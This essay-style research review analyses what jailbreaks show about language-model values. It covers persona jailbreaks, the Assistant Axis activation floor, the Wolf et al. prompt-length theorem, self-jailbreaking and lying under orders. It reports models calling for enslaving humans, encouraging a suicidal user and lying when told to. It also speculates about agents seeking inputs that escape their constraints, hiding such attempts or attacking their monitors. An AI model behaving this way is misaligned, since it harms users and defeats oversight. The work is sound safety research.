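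There is some direct evidence that answering harmful requests and having generally bad values can occur separately. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Yet models trained this way still typically refused openly harmful requests. Other models, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so without showing the same broad misalignment.

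Whether a model answers or refuses harmful requests is therefore a poor indicator of what else it will do. The experiment doesn't settle what a jailbroken model's values are, because it changed the models' weights and a jailbreak changes only the prompt. But it is evidence against inferring a model's general moral outlook from its refusals alone.

### Whether a jailbreak replaces the character

Another commenter on the LessWrong post rejected its assumption that a language model is a single agent. A model can write the words of many characters, and safety training makes one of them, the helpful and harmless Assistant, the default. A prompt that tells the model to be somebody else replaces the Assistant with a different character but leaves the Assistant's values unchanged. On this account, the question of whether the model as a whole is aligned has no single answer, because some of its characters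 are aligned and others are not.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a general version of this idea, in which models learn to imitate people and fictional characters during pretraining, and later training refines one character, the Assistant. This would explain why Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who writes flawed code on request may just be helpful, while someone who slips flaws in secretly probably has bad intentions. Marks and colleagues think that some jailbreaks, such as nonsense suffixes, don't replace the Assistant but make the model portray it badly, much as a drunk author might lose control of a character.

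In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon. They then subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average for the default Assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant's end of the axis, and bards and ghosts lie near the other. The questions invited opinions, for instance about people who take credit for others' work, so the method didn't build refusal of harmful requests into the axis.

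They then tried 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. If these attacks work by moving the model away from the Assistant, holding it in place should stop them. Lu and colleagues did this by setting a floor τ under the activation's position on the axis:

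$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here **h** is the activation and **v** is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 4, the formula adds 3 units along the axis to an activation that has only 1, and leaves an activation that has 5 unchanged. Setting the floor near the Assistant's usual position, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without an overall drop in scores on four tests of ability.

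This is good causal evidence that moving away from the Assistant is part of how persona jailbreaks work. But the account is incomplete, because a 60% cut from the starting rates would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%, many times the rate without a jailbreak. Either the axis captures only part of what makes the Assistant behave well, or some of these prompts succeed while the model is still acting as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single linear direction probably misses some of the Assistant's character.

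One conversation fits the account especially well. A prompt gave Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved far from the Assistant while it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the activations drifted back. After that, Qwen refused half the time when the user asked about getting a fake passport, so whatever made it refuse had survived the jailbreak.

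But distance from the Assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. In a larger experiment on Qwen, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role and a harmless question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so it accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and how often it occurs then depends heavily on the new character.

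The same study also found failures when nobody was attacking the models. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the Assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama encouraged a user who was expressing suicidal thoughts. Another AI system played the users, so real conversations may differ. The three models were also neither frontier systems nor reasoning models. Still, it is hard to call the failures misuse, because nobody designed these conversations as jailbreaks.

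In reply to the persona account, Andreoletti argued on LessWrong that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Alignment by default predicts that developers can easily train a good persona and that they can easily make it dominant enough to withstand realistic attacks. Andreoletti sees jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second prediction and weaker evidence against the first. The commenter who had proposed the persona account agreed about the second. This division is right, because a user who receives harmful instructions is not helped by a well-meaning character that would have refused. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona.

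The persona account also leaves open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in an AI system, and Marks and colleagues are unsure. The network might have no goals of its own and only simulate characters, or it might have goals that the Assistant doesn't share and play the Assistant to pursue them. In the second case, even a perfectly stable Assistant with excellent values would not guarantee a safe system.

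### What Wolf and colleagues proved

People often cite a theorem as proof that no amount of training can fix jailbreaks. It comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, and it formalises an idea close to the persona account. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

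$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The weight α is the bad component's share before the model has read any prompt, and safety training may make it tiny. But a prompt s changes the odds between the two components to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that the bad component would be far more likely to write therefore makes the model behave more like that component.

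The theorem also needs a way to score behaviour, from −1 for a very bad sentence to +1 for a very good one, and it makes two assumptions. The bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. And the components must remain distinguishable: however many sentences somebody has sampled from the bad component, the average KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence must exceed a fixed β. Given these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

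$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\Big).$$

Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If the values are 20 and 5, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million. A typical sentence from it multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, so four such sentences make the odds even. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives just over five sentences. Even a very rare component can therefore dominate after a short prompt, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

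The theorem is about average scores, so it doesn't show that every possible output has a prompt that makes it almost certain. A commenter on the LessWrong post cited the theorem for that claim, then retracted it after rereading the paper. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with "a finite probability". If γ is −0.2, the theorem guarantees an average close to −0.2, which is possible even if only about a fifth of the sentences score below zero. No particular sentence, such as a step in a recipe, has to become likely. A small chance of a bad answer also doesn't prove that the model contains a component that stays bad under every prompt. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but not every mixture meets the two conditions.

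The theorem also gives little information about how hard an attack is to find. Its proof builds the prompt by sampling from the bad component, which a real attacker can't separate from the rest of the model. As a substitute for that component, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to be disagreeable. They fed its sentences to the original model, which began to behave the same way after about three. This worked well, but it required a model with the bad behaviour already trained in. Another commenter compared the situation to cryptography, where every lock has a password that opens it and security depends on how hard the password is to find.

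Within the theory, some defences help a little by increasing the length of text an attacker needs. If the developer samples 100 replies and shows the user the best one, the required length rises by log(100)/β, which is less than one sentence when β is 5. A well-behaved system prompt adds an amount roughly proportional to its length. In a conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. The theorem doesn't cover systems that add something to the frozen model, such as an output filter or Lu and colleagues' floor on activations.

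Safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. They present this effect of training as a conjecture, based on two behaviours. In the formula, a fivefold increase in β cuts the required prompt to a fifth of its length unless log(1/α) also rises.

The proof depends little on the component being bad. Under the mirrored assumptions, a mostly malicious model with a tiny well-behaved component would have a prompt that made it behave well. The theorem describes how strongly such a model's behaviour depends on context, whatever the model's usual values are. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence is also less orderly than in a simple mixture. In the theory, evidence from the whole prompt adds up, but in their conversations the latest user message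 best predicted where the model would be on the Assistant Axis.

### From an image classifier to an agent

An agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, differs from an image classifier in ways that can make attacks less or more serious.

An agent opens files, visits web pages and writes notes to itself, so its actions determine much of what it will read, whereas an image classifier has no influence over which picture it sees next. An agent that wants to keep its constraints can avoid text that might undermine them, as the optimists hope. But an agent with a persistent goal that conflicts with its constraints has a reason to look for inputs that would release it from them. Developers who caught an agent doing this would train against it, and that training could also favour agents that hide the attempt. An agent might also attack another model, such as one that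 scores its work or monitors it.

It is therefore only a limited comfort that today's jailbreaks come from users and not from the model. A milder form of self-persuasion has already appeared in models with no known persistent goal. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that reasoning models trained on harmless mathematics or code problems began to talk themselves out of their safety training, in part by assuming without evidence that the user had innocent intentions. No attacker had to supply this reasoning, though nothing in this suggests that the models were trying to escape their constraints.

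An agent's work also lasts much longer than a single classification, so errors have more chances to occur and to be undone. A tiny risk of a serious mistake at each step adds up over a long task, but so does a small chance at each step that the agent will break off an attack that needs many steps to do damage. Lu and colleagues' conversations show both patterns. The information broker returned to the Assistant after a few ordinary questions, while the emotional conversations kept moving away from it.

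Unlike a standard image classifier, which must assign one of its labels to every picture, a language model can flag a request that looks like a trick, as o1 did with the coded request in OpenAI's example. This should be a large advantage, but so far models use the ability unreliably, and Ri and colleagues found that reversals in the written reasoning seldom changed the answer.

The harm from a failure also differs. One wrong label usually does limited damage, so a developer can reasonably care about the average. Optimists reason similarly about values. They argue that a training method that gave 99 models in 100 good values would nearly solve the problem, whereas a filter that stops 99% of attacks may soon stop very few, because attackers switch to the ones that work. This contrast is fair as long as nobody is trying to subvert the model. But an agent that reads strangers' messages and can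 delete a company's backups faces attackers, and a single irreversible action may matter more than thousands of good ones. Worst-case tests are more relevant to such an agent than to a chatbot with no tools, even if they show nothing about how it would behave when nobody is attacking it.

### Honesty, correction and shutdown

Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusal, and the results don't fully carry over even from one kind of refusal to another. Joad and colleagues found that models still refused many incomplete or unanswerable requests after the safety refusal direction was removed. Other dispositions could be more or less robust than refusal.

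In a few experiments, researchers tested more than refusal. Wolf and colleagues tested agreeableness in Llama-2 and got similar results for attitudes to immigration, so prompts can shift at least some traits that have little to do with refusing. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, examined what else changes when somebody deletes the refusal direction from a model's weights. Original and edited versions of two models made 21,600 forecasts of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, yet the edited versions predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often in one family and 7.4 points more often in the other. The edited versions also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions.

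Stated confidence fell slightly in one edited model and clearly rose in the other. Removing refusal evidently changes other behavior too, in ways that nobody could have predicted from the refusals themselves. However, optimism about share prices isn't dishonesty, and editing weights may disturb a model in ways that a prompt would not.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) comes closest to testing honesty under attack. It used 537 test items that order small open models to lie. The researchers either translated the order into Spanish and Chinese or kept it in English and added four earlier turns in which the assistant had already lied. Translation, which often defeats refusal, made little difference because the models already lied when ordered to in English. Adding the earlier lies raised one 1-billion-parameter model's rate of honest answers from 50.4%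 to 65.3%. The model copied the format of the earlier answers and then stated what it believed.

These models had little resistance to overcome, so the experiment tests a conflict between honesty and obedience more than an attack on a well-trained habit of honesty. The researchers also tried a defence, using English prompts to edit the weights so that the models would resist orders to lie. One edited model stayed honest 93% to 94% of the time under the translated orders, but on two others a plain English instruction to be honest worked better than the edit. The protection was partly specific to the language used to build it, like the refusal training that Wei and colleagues described. The edit could also go too far when a user asked for a false claim in role play, where one model's compliance fell from 98% to 54%, mostly because it corrected the claim.

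A brief search found no experiment that measured how a jailbreak affects whether a model accepts correction or shutdown, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Such a test would be simple to set up in a simulation. An operator would tell an agent to stop, with and without an attack in its context, and researchers would count how often it obeys.

An attack's effect on a model's acceptance of shutdown is hard to predict from work on refusal, because accepting shutdown means following an instruction rather than declining one. A suffix that makes a model more compliant might therefore make it easier to switch off, unless the attacker's text includes an instruction to ignore the operator. A persona jailbreak could make shutdown easier or harder, depending on how obedient the new character is.
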